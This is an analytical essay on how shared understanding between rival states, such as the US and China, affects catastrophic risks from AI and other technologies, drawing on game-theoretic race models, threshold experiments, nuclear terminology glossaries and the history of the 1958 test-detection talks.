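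### When both sides know and neither acts

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people come to follow shared practices they never explicitly agreed on. On his account, it is enough that some situation gives everyone reason to believe the thing and reason to believe that the others have noticed the situation too. Nobody has to think through the whole endless chain, which would be impossible. If ministers from North and South sit at one table while a scientist shows the germ passing through the filter, each sees the demonstration and sees the other watching. The further steps follow, provided each assumes the other has ordinary good sense.

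Sending messages back and forth does not achieve the same thing. In a well-known puzzle from computer science, two generals camp on either side of an enemy and can win only by attacking together. They communicate through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes to attack at dawn but will not move until he knows the proposal arrived, so the other sends a confirmation. The second general now cannot tell whether his confirmation arrived, so he wants one in return. However many messengers get through, the general who sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

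The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this puzzle into a formal game in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Adapted to the two laboratories, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Each state can keep its laboratory closed or open it to joint inspection. If the filters are faulty and both states open, each gains 2. A state that opens alone gives away secrets and loses 3. A state that stays closed gains and loses nothing. If the filters are sound, which both think more likely at the start, neither has any reason to open.
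2. Only North can test the filters. If they are faulty, its computer automatically sends South a message, South's computer automatically confirms it, North's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes astray. Each message has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so.
3. If South receives nothing, it concludes that the filters are probably sound and stays closed.
4. Suppose North finds a fault but receives no confirmation. Either its own message went astray (probability 0.1), or the message arrived and the confirmation went astray (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that South heard nothing is therefore 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 per cent, and in that case South stays closed. Even if South would open in the other case, opening gives North an average of 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 3, or about −0.6. North stays closed.
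5. Suppose South receives the message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 53 per cent chance that North never got the confirmation, and North then stays closed, as step 4 showed. So South stays closed too.

The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a hundred. Both states know that the filters are faulty, and each may know that the other knows, yet neither opens its laboratory. A more reliable line does not help as long as a state loses more by opening alone than it gains by opening together, because the earlier message is always slightly more likely to have failed to arrive than the later one.

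Rubinstein found it hard to imagine a real player holding back after seventeen messages, and officials surely stop reasoning after two or three steps. The lesson for governments is probably only that private assurances may not be enough for a step that is dangerous to take alone, especially since diplomatic messages can fail without any technical fault. A foreign ministry may receive a warning that its generals never see, or see and do not believe.

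Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, suggest that publishing a summary of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese AI experts could create common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried. That might keep each side from omitting safety measures because it expects the other to omit them. But they also recommend confidentiality about who said what, and possibly about who attended, so that people speak freely. A summary without names is weaker evidence of who is worried. Publication also makes only the words common knowledge, and readers still have to judge whether the speakers meant them.

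### One word for safety and security

The two sides may understand the same words differently. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually call protecting the public from an infected laboratory worker "safety" and protecting the germ from a thief "security". If North and South agreed to improve laboratory *anquan*, one might introduce health checks and the other armed guards, and each would believe it had kept the agreement.

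Chinese speakers can distinguish safety from security. The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which American and Chinese scientists published in 2008, defines the two separately for nuclear weapons. Safety, *anquanxing*, is the ability to avoid accidents from misuse, deterioration or sudden faults. Security, *bao'anxing*, is the ability to prevent unauthorised use. Yet the book's Chinese title uses *he anquan* for "nuclear security". The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which experts from five governments wrote, uses the same phrase for "nuclear safety" and *anbao* for security. Its Russian text uses *bezopasnost* for both and adds "physical" for security.

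The same problem arises with AI, where *anquan* can mean either safety or security. English speakers also use the two terms inconsistently. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, which is awkward to translate into Chinese, and the United States and China use different names for their new AI dialogue.

### What the nuclear glossaries settled

The 2008 glossary grew out of almost twenty years of meetings between two groups of arms control scientists, one from the US National Academy of Sciences and one from the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament. The members knew each other well and had interpreters, but they often found that they understood the same terms differently. In April 2006 they decided to compile a list. The Chinese group drafted the initial set of terms, and the two sides worked on it by email and at meetings in Beijing. Experts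 in both countries reviewed the text before the groups settled it in November 2007. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) described the aim as reducing misunderstandings between two nuclear powers that had fought in Korea and might conceivably confront each other again.

For most of the book's roughly 1,000 terms, the compilers gave only a translation, because they saw little risk of confusion. For others they agreed on a definition and gave it in both languages. Where usage varies even within one language, they listed several meanings, including four for "nuclear weapon". NATO's definition covers the complete explosive assembly, while Russia's also includes the means of delivering and controlling it, so a promise to count weapons could mean different things under each. Where the two sides could not agree on a meaning, the compilers wanted each at least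 to understand how the other used the word. Even this modest goal is useful, because it can help a state avoid mistaking a rival's disagreement for consent.

Some of the undefined pairs are surprising. The book translates "strategic stability" and "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" but doesn't define them, although strategists argue constantly about both. It also leaves "nuclear weapon accidents" and "nuclear material incident" undefined. Two governments that wanted to warn each other of such events would find the right words in the book, but it wouldn't help them decide which events were serious enough to report.

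The National Academies credit this work with leading to an intergovernmental glossary. The P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), set up a working group in 2011, and China coordinated it. In a statement reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026), the five said they wanted to make their nuclear consultations more efficient. China submitted the first edition on behalf of all five, according to the *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015).

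That edition disappointed some states without nuclear weapons. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) explains that the five had borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and left out vocabulary related to disarmament. One critic found the exercise insulting when the same powers were already questioning their earlier disarmament commitments. Officials replied that narrowing differences of interpretation is technical groundwork for disarmament, and that by adopting old definitions the five had reaffirmed them. This reply is partly right, because even if each government had used a definition for years, joint publication makes it common knowledge that all five accept it. The effect is limited, however, because the foreword to the 2022 edition states that the glossary has no legal status and commits nobody to any position in later talks.

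According to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out a different gap. The five powers had defined technical terms precisely but omitted general ones on which American and Chinese thinking differs, such as "threat" and "deterrence", the second of which the scientists had defined in 2008. Li said that the United States considers an actor a threat when it has both the ability and the intent to do harm, while China treats any potentially dangerous situation as a "security challenge", regardless of intent. If Li is right, an American official could sincerely say that a laboratory that might leak by accident was no threat because nobody there intended harm, and a Chinese official could sincerely object.

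The 2022 edition added a chapter on verification, but its section on strategic policy has only three entries and takes up about two pages, compared with fourteen pages for the section on International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. The P5 Working Group made decisions by consensus, so any of the five states could keep out a disputed term, which may explain the imbalance. The foreword also differs between languages, giving 60 as the number of new terms in the English, French and Russian versions but as the total number of entries in the Chinese version.

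Guest and colleagues advise the organisers of international meetings to create glossaries of key AI safety terms, and think that bringing experts together to write them may be a good basis for cooperation. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published a general vocabulary of AI in 2022, but it is an industrial standard, not the result of talks between rival governments about catastrophe. In such talks, "parameter" and "training run" should be easy to define, but "loss of control" and "serious incident" will be much harder. A government would need to know what its rival meant by these terms before it could interpret a warning, or the lack of one.

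## Why would a common understanding lower the risk, and when could it raise it?

Rival governments might need years to agree on what counts as a "serious incident", and the effort is only worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe less likely. There are two main reasons to think it would. States that compare their evidence are less likely to act on one state's mistake, and states that agree about a danger may find that being careful is in their own interest. Simple mathematics supports both reasons but also shows when they fail.

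### One wrong judgement is enough

When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic actor's judgement determines whether it is taken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and introduces it with an example in which any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one decides that the benefits are greater and releases the aerosols, which cools the whole planet.

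Suppose the step is harmful, and each of n actors has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, that is 5 per cent for one actor, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty, even if every actor is careful and wants what is best for everyone.

Auctions have a similar problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. A state that is alone in thinking a step safe should likewise consider whether the others have noticed a danger it missed.

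If states compare their judgements before acting, the risk falls quickly. In the table, p is still 0.05, and ten actors have agreed that none of them will act until a certain number think the step is safe.

| Number who must think the step safe | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% |
| 6 of 10 (a majority) | about 0.0003% |

Actors can also pool the evidence behind their judgements. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor estimates the value of the step with a random error. If the step's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single actor wrongly takes the step 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four actors deciding separately does so about half the time. If the four average their estimates and act on the result, the standard deviation of the error halves, and the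 chance of a wrong action falls to about 2 per cent. An actor who can't consult the others can still help by requiring stronger evidence than it would if only it could act.

These figures assume independent errors, but ten governments may rely on the same flawed study, or ten AI developers on the same test that misses a fault. If all ten actors make the same mistake, the chance that anyone goes ahead drops from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, but when it happens, all ten go ahead and none of them has recognised the mistake and can warn the others. The average number of actors that go ahead is 0.5 in both cases. Separate errors are worse if a single release does all the damage, but a shared error is worse if ten releases do far more damage than one, perhaps because no unharmed country remains to help the others.

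A common understanding can cause a shared error. When ten governments adopt one panel's assessment instead of judging for themselves, they all repeat any mistake it makes. Relying on the panel makes sense if it is right much more often than any single government, but not if its members are reluctant to disagree. It would be safer for governments to form their own views first and compare them afterwards.

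Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who have shared all their evidence may still disagree, and that sharing is sometimes itself dangerous, as when scientists must decide whether to publish instructions for making a germ. The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because a single refusal can block it. If a useful safety agreement requires ten signatures, and each state has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthless, the agreement has about a 40 per cent chance of failing.

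Some people dispute that the unilateralist's curse is harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, complains that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Many advances began with people who defied the opinion of their time, which gives the objection some support. Bostrom and his co-authors themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that older societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. I think the objection is strong for ideas and political disclosures, which others can answer or correct, but much weaker for a released pathogen, which nobody can take back.

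### A race between two states

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the same outcome. Rivals also want to beat each other, so a model of a race has to include the reward for winning. Suppose two states are developing a dangerous technology, and each can be careful or fast. The table shows what one state gains, not counting accidents.

| | The other is careful | The other is fast |
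|---|---|---|
| **This state is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state is fast** | 4 | 2 |

Each fast state also adds a chance q of an accident that makes both states lose 10. Each state therefore loses 10q on average if one is fast, and 20q if both are.

If the other state is careful, care brings 3 and speed brings 4 − 10q, so care is better once q exceeds 0.1. If the other state is fast, care brings −10q and speed brings 2 − 20q, so care is better once q exceeds 0.2. This gives three cases:

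- When q is below 0.1, speed pays whatever the other state does.
- When q is between 0.1 and 0.2, each state does best by doing the same as the other.
- When q is above 0.2, care pays whatever the other state does.

In the first case, the two states may fully understand and agree on the danger and still race. At q = 0.05, each gets 2 − 1 = 1, although both would have had 3 if they had been careful. Shared understanding does not help here, and they would need an enforceable agreement. In the third case, belief in the danger is enough to make both states careful, and neither has to trust the other.

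One state's low estimate of the danger can be enough to start a race that the other does not want. Suppose one state believes q is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.15. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would be careful if the first were, but it can see that the first will race, so it races too. If the second state is right about the danger, each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1.

If both states believe that q is 0.15, mutual care becomes stable, because each gets 3 and a state that switched to speed would get only 2.5. A race is also stable, because a state that became careful alone would get −1.5 instead of −1. Each state's best choice therefore depends on the probability, r, that it thinks its rival will be careful. Care brings an average of 3r − 1.5(1 − r) and speed brings 2.5r − (1 − r), so care is the better choice only if r is above 0.5.

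For other values of q between 0.1 and 0.2, the confidence needed is 2 − 10q. It is 80 per cent when both states put q at 0.12, and 20 per cent when both put it at 0.18. Agreement that a danger is serious can therefore make up for some lack of trust. Common knowledge also matters here, because a state that doubts whether its rival shares its belief will doubt whether its rival will be careful.

With the same numbers, we can see why states distrust each other's warnings. A state that privately puts q at 0.05 intends to be fast, and it expects 3.5 if its rival is careful but only 1 if its rival is also fast. It would therefore gain by convincing the rival that q is above 0.2, whether or not that is true. The rival can work this out, so it has good reason to ignore the warning. This problem doesn't arise with evidence that the rival can check for itself or has helped to produce.

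Accurate good news can be harmful in this game. Suppose both states believe q is 0.15 and are careful, and then joint research correctly convinces them that it is 0.05. Both now go fast. Each gets 1 instead of 3, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to about 10 per cent. A new safety method that lowered q by the same amount would have the same effect. If the states were already going fast, however, the method would cut the risk from about 30 per cent to about 10.

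These payoffs are invented, and real states choose many times, not once. But *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economics paper, also finds the middle case in a more elaborate model, where firms' research adds to a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first.

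People in a laboratory also seem to match their opponents' choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players with a 90 per cent maximum were not significantly less likely to choose unsafe development than those with a 60 per cent maximum. In a later analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Fernández Domingos and Han also found that falling behind encouraged unsafe development.

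This suggests that telling rivals about a larger danger may do little while they are watching each other's speed. But the researchers had not planned that second analysis in advance. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's accident harms both.

### Does exact knowledge of a danger help?

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a shared danger directly. They had climate change in mind, but they did not mention it to the players. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, report results from 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. The game went as follows:

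1. Each player had €11 to spend, plus €20 set aside to cover losses.
2. A player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players.
3. Players first proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Neither announcement was binding.
4. They then made their real contributions. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

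When the threshold was 150 chips and everyone in a group contributed 15, each player earned €12.50 on top of the €20. If nobody contributed, each player lost €4. Some groups knew the exact threshold, while others knew only its range. For those groups, a computerised spinning wheel picked the number afterwards. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
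|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

In the second version, the six groups that were not completely safe still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one group out of thirty had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7 per cent.

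The sudden drop between the second and third versions occurs because an extra chip becomes worth less to its buyer than it costs. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The break-even width is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would fail beyond that width.

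The first and last versions come from a 2012 study by the same two researchers, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. That study also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss, as opposed to the position of the threshold, made no difference to how well groups cooperated.

All the players in a group had the same information, even when it was vague, so the experiments tested whether more exact knowledge helps, not whether agreement does. In the version with the widest range, players proposed an average group total of 166 chips but contributed 77. They understood that the group needed to do a lot, but no single chip made enough difference to the player who contributed it.

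If states behave similarly, they can cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a pandemic would be, but they need to know fairly precisely how much precaution will prevent one. That is discouraging for most of these dangers. Nobody can say to within a few per cent how capable an AI model must be before its developers lose control of it, and in many laboratories the risk may fall gradually as people take more care, with no threshold.

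A later experiment had less bleak results. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a similar game played by 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six over ten rounds, so that players could respond to what others had paid. Groups that knew the threshold ($120) had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 still had a 42 per cent chance. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A vague warning did not help (38 per cent), and a precise one seemed to (61 per cent), although with ten groups in each version that improvement could have been luck. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which would have cost each player only about $2 more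 than a fair share of the expected threshold.

Students playing for a few euros are an imperfect stand-in for states. They were anonymous, had equal resources and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments deal with each other for decades and can offer trade or threaten sanctions, which should make cooperation easier. But they also have unequal stakes, domestic opponents and military secrets. A government would first have to believe the scientists who told it where the threshold was, whereas the students could rely on a fair spinning wheel. I would not apply any of the percentages to states. The reasoning about what one more chip is worth applies better, because any actor that compares what it would give up with what it would itself gain faces the same problem.

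### When knowing more makes a race worse

In the experiments, better information about the danger either helped or did nothing. Information about rivals can raise the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to that team as a disaster.

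Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the first column, a team that knows nothing about capabilities has too little to gain from cutting safety, so it is fully careful. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety to compensate if it is weak. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, because the other team may abandon safety altogether to catch up. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader is completely safe. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

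The exception is the second column, where teams dislike each other less and cutting corners matters more than capability. There, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still the safest. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams might share more information in some situations and keep it secret in others, but they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

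In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and apply the model to states developing a military technology. If one state's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐᵈ), where m measures how decisive a lead is and e is about 2.718. With a lead of 0.5, that chance is about 62 per cent when m is 1 and over 99 per cent when m is 10.

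When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect usually outweighs the second, so public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. They therefore keep the earlier warning only for those races.

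The race to build the first atomic bomb shows how ignorance about a rival can be dangerous. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the threat. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about how far apart the rivals were might have slowed the race.

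American and Chinese AI developers are in a less comfortable position. Public tests put them only months apart, and each can see the other's scores. If a lead of a few months would decide everything, both models predict the most corner-cutting in this situation. If it would not, the scores may be harmless or even reassuring. Nobody knows whether such a lead would be decisive, but governments act on what they believe, so a shared belief that the winner takes everything could be dangerous even if it is false. Knowing whether superintelligence is possible may matter too, since *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that certainty that it can be built encourages states to race.

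Hiding the scores would not obviously be safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measures of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and might even go to war with each expecting to win. The race models leave out this risk because the only catastrophe they include is an accident with the technology.

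The models also assume that everyone already understands the danger. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, every team knows that a safety level of 0.3 means a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The information that raises the risk is about who is ahead. The results are therefore not evidence against a shared understanding of the danger, but they show that rivals can all understand the danger perfectly and still run a 42 per cent risk of disaster.

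### Warnings that also reveal progress

It can be hard to warn others about a danger without also revealing who is ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic was warning the people who needed to repair that software, but it was also telling competitors that it had a model able to find such vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026) recounts this episode and models the problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

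In the model, two laboratories are in a race. If one discovers that its system has a dangerous capability, it can publish proof of the danger without describing its progress. Defenders then take precautions. The rival believes the proof, but it also knows that more advanced projects discover dangerous capabilities more often, so the proof gives it evidence about its own position in the race.

Suppose that the rival would gain 5 by speeding up if the first laboratory is well advanced, and 1 if it is not. It would also lose 2 by speeding up, or 3 if the danger is real. Without any warning, the rival thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the first laboratory is well advanced. Its expected gain is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, and its expected loss is slightly more than 2 because the danger might be real, so it keeps to its planned pace. A warning that convinces the rival the danger is real raises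 the expected loss to 3. But if the warning also leads the rival to put the chance that the first laboratory is well advanced at 60 per cent, the expected gain rises to 3.4, and the rival speeds up.

Warnings can prompt a rival to speed up, but this effect partly limits itself. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose if a rival tries to catch up, so it publishes warnings less often, which makes a warning weaker evidence of progress than it first appears. In Ding's model, the rival often speeds up after only some warnings. If it did so after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would publish them that trying to catch up would not be worthwhile.

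In the paper's model, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too. Some warnings make the rival hurry, but a laboratory that expected the hurry to outweigh the precautions would have stayed silent. Outside rewards can reverse this result. A government that pays for warnings gets more of them, but each one also becomes more likely to speed up the rival, and a large enough payment can increase the total risk. A laboratory that gains customers or prestige from an alarming announcement has a similar outside reward, so "fear-based marketing" would be a reason for concern even if the warning were entirely true.

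It is not clear how often any of this happens. OpenAI expanded its own programme that gives trusted users access to cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published test results alongside its warning, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

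Governments could try to share what they know about safety without revealing much about who is ahead. A joint assessment could combine findings from several laboratories, without naming them or giving their scores, to explain how accidents happen and which precautions work. This would be fairly easy for a fault that many systems share, but much harder for a danger that only the world's most advanced model can produce, because any credible description of the danger would reveal that somebody had built the model.

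## When has shared science changed what states did?

A joint assessment makes nobody safer unless governments act on it. Political scientists who study when governments do so often use the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts across countries who share causal beliefs and a policy aim and whom governments consult. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special journal issue on the subject, gave the standard definition. The members are recognised experts in some field, and they share four things:

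- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem, and therefore about which policies would reduce it
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy project on which they work together

Economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, because they share training but not aims, though a group of Keynesians promoting particular policies might be one. An industry lobby has common aims, but it would carry on if new findings undermined its causal beliefs, whereas Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate. This standard is demanding, and historians seldom get to see whether a group would meet it.

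In outline, Haas thinks experts' beliefs reach policy like this:

1. A government faces a problem whose consequences it cannot estimate, often after a shock such as an accident or an alarming discovery. It may not even know which policy would serve its own interests.
2. It consults experts, who explain causes and effects and rule out some of the options.
3. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine.
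4. Their government persuades others, or experts elsewhere pick up the same ideas through journals and conferences, and the policies of different states converge.
5. The resulting institutions can keep states cooperating even after the balance of power has changed.

Haas acknowledges that leaders may ask for advice only to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame later. Power also limits what experts can achieve. He cites John Ikenberry, who studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. The theory also doesn't require experts to be right, only to meet their own standards of evidence, so a mistaken belief can reach governments by the same five steps.

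The presence of scientists at a negotiation is weak evidence that they changed the outcome. For each case, it helps to know what the experts agreed on, what governments did next, and whether the governments had other reasons to do it.

### Detecting nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union asked their scientists to work out together how to detect nuclear tests before diplomats negotiated a ban. The United States had long refused to ban tests without a way to catch violators, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. An American official said in ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that Washington would accept no plan without on-site inspection. President Eisenhower proposed the joint study. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May.

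The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account in the CIA's journal, describes how the two sides came to agree on how to detect explosions in the air, which produce pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. The Soviet delegation first claimed that listening posts could detect explosions at very long range. Three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and showed that the true ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted their draft almost unchanged.

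Underground explosions were harder to identify, because only the shaking of the ground reveals a well-buried test from a distance, and earthquakes shake the ground too. The experts accepted one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while an earthquake makes it first move down at some stations. The Western experts wanted five stations to record a clear first movement.

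This rule largely determined the size of the network. To identify explosions of one kiloton (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15), the Americans calculated that the network would need about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation offered 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested aiming at five kilotons instead, and the conference settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of five-kiloton events. Estimates of how many other events would need inspection ranged from 20 to 100 a year.

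Scoville concluded that the Soviet side would give way to a sound technical position, firmly held. His own account suggests that Moscow may instead have decided it wanted a treaty and told its scientists to stop arguing. When the West proposed collecting debris by aircraft, the Soviet scientists delayed for weeks, apparently waiting for instructions, and then agreed.

The experts had also left open who would decide when to inspect. The West wanted every unexplained event to trigger an inspection, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto. Still, the experts had declared a "workable and effective control system" feasible, and the diplomats began negotiating on 31 October.

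Their conclusions about underground tests depended on a single 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, and in January it told the Soviet delegation that the planned network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that American officials were told the new data were much more reliable than the old. At the same meeting they considered how the public would view a breakdown of talks over controls.

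Scientists from both countries met again in November and December 1959 to examine the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how far apart they ended up. Each side drew a line relating the yield of an explosion in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, M:

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
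| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Earthquakes a year larger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The lines nearly meet at 20 kilotons but are far apart for small explosions, which a cheating state would be most likely to try. The weaker the signal, the more earthquakes of similar size it could be confused with, and the more inspections are needed.

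Much of the disagreement was about which measurements to trust. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where signals were weak, and an American statistician accused them of distorting the numbers. Leaving out those stations had some basis, since Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that a layer deep in the earth weakens seismic waves at roughly those distances.

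Barth found that every scientist sided with his own country. The data were poor enough for honest people to interpret them the way their governments preferred. Barth found no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The Americans also weren't simply arguing for the policy they preferred, since Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, both defended the theory that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken its signal by up to 300 times.

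Later measurements matched neither line. Richards and Zavales cite work from 1981 that puts a one-kiloton explosion in typical Nevada rock at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two. At the main Soviet test site the figure is 4.45, higher than either side's. American fears about monitoring were badly exaggerated. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but the real number was about zero. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, without the network the experts had designed.

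In early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In July the two governments gave up on banning underground tests and within ten days agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty provided for no inspections, because each side expected to detect violations with its own instruments. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, had tried to meet his Soviet colleagues in Moscow, but his hosts said they were all away or unavailable.

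The experts' agreement on atmospheric tests probably helped, since it made a treaty without inspectors thinkable. But the two governments had other strong reasons to sign. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public since 1954, when an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The treaty also let their weapons laboratories keep testing underground, where six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades. A ban on underground tests might have failed even if the seismologists had agreed, because Kennedy faced strong opposition in Congress.

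### An American theory reaches Moscow

Unlike the Geneva scientists, who argued over things they could measure, another group of experts tried to persuade the Soviet Union of a theory about nuclear war that nobody could test. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that this American epistemic community did much to create the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. In his account, leaders depended on experts' models because they had no experience of nuclear war.

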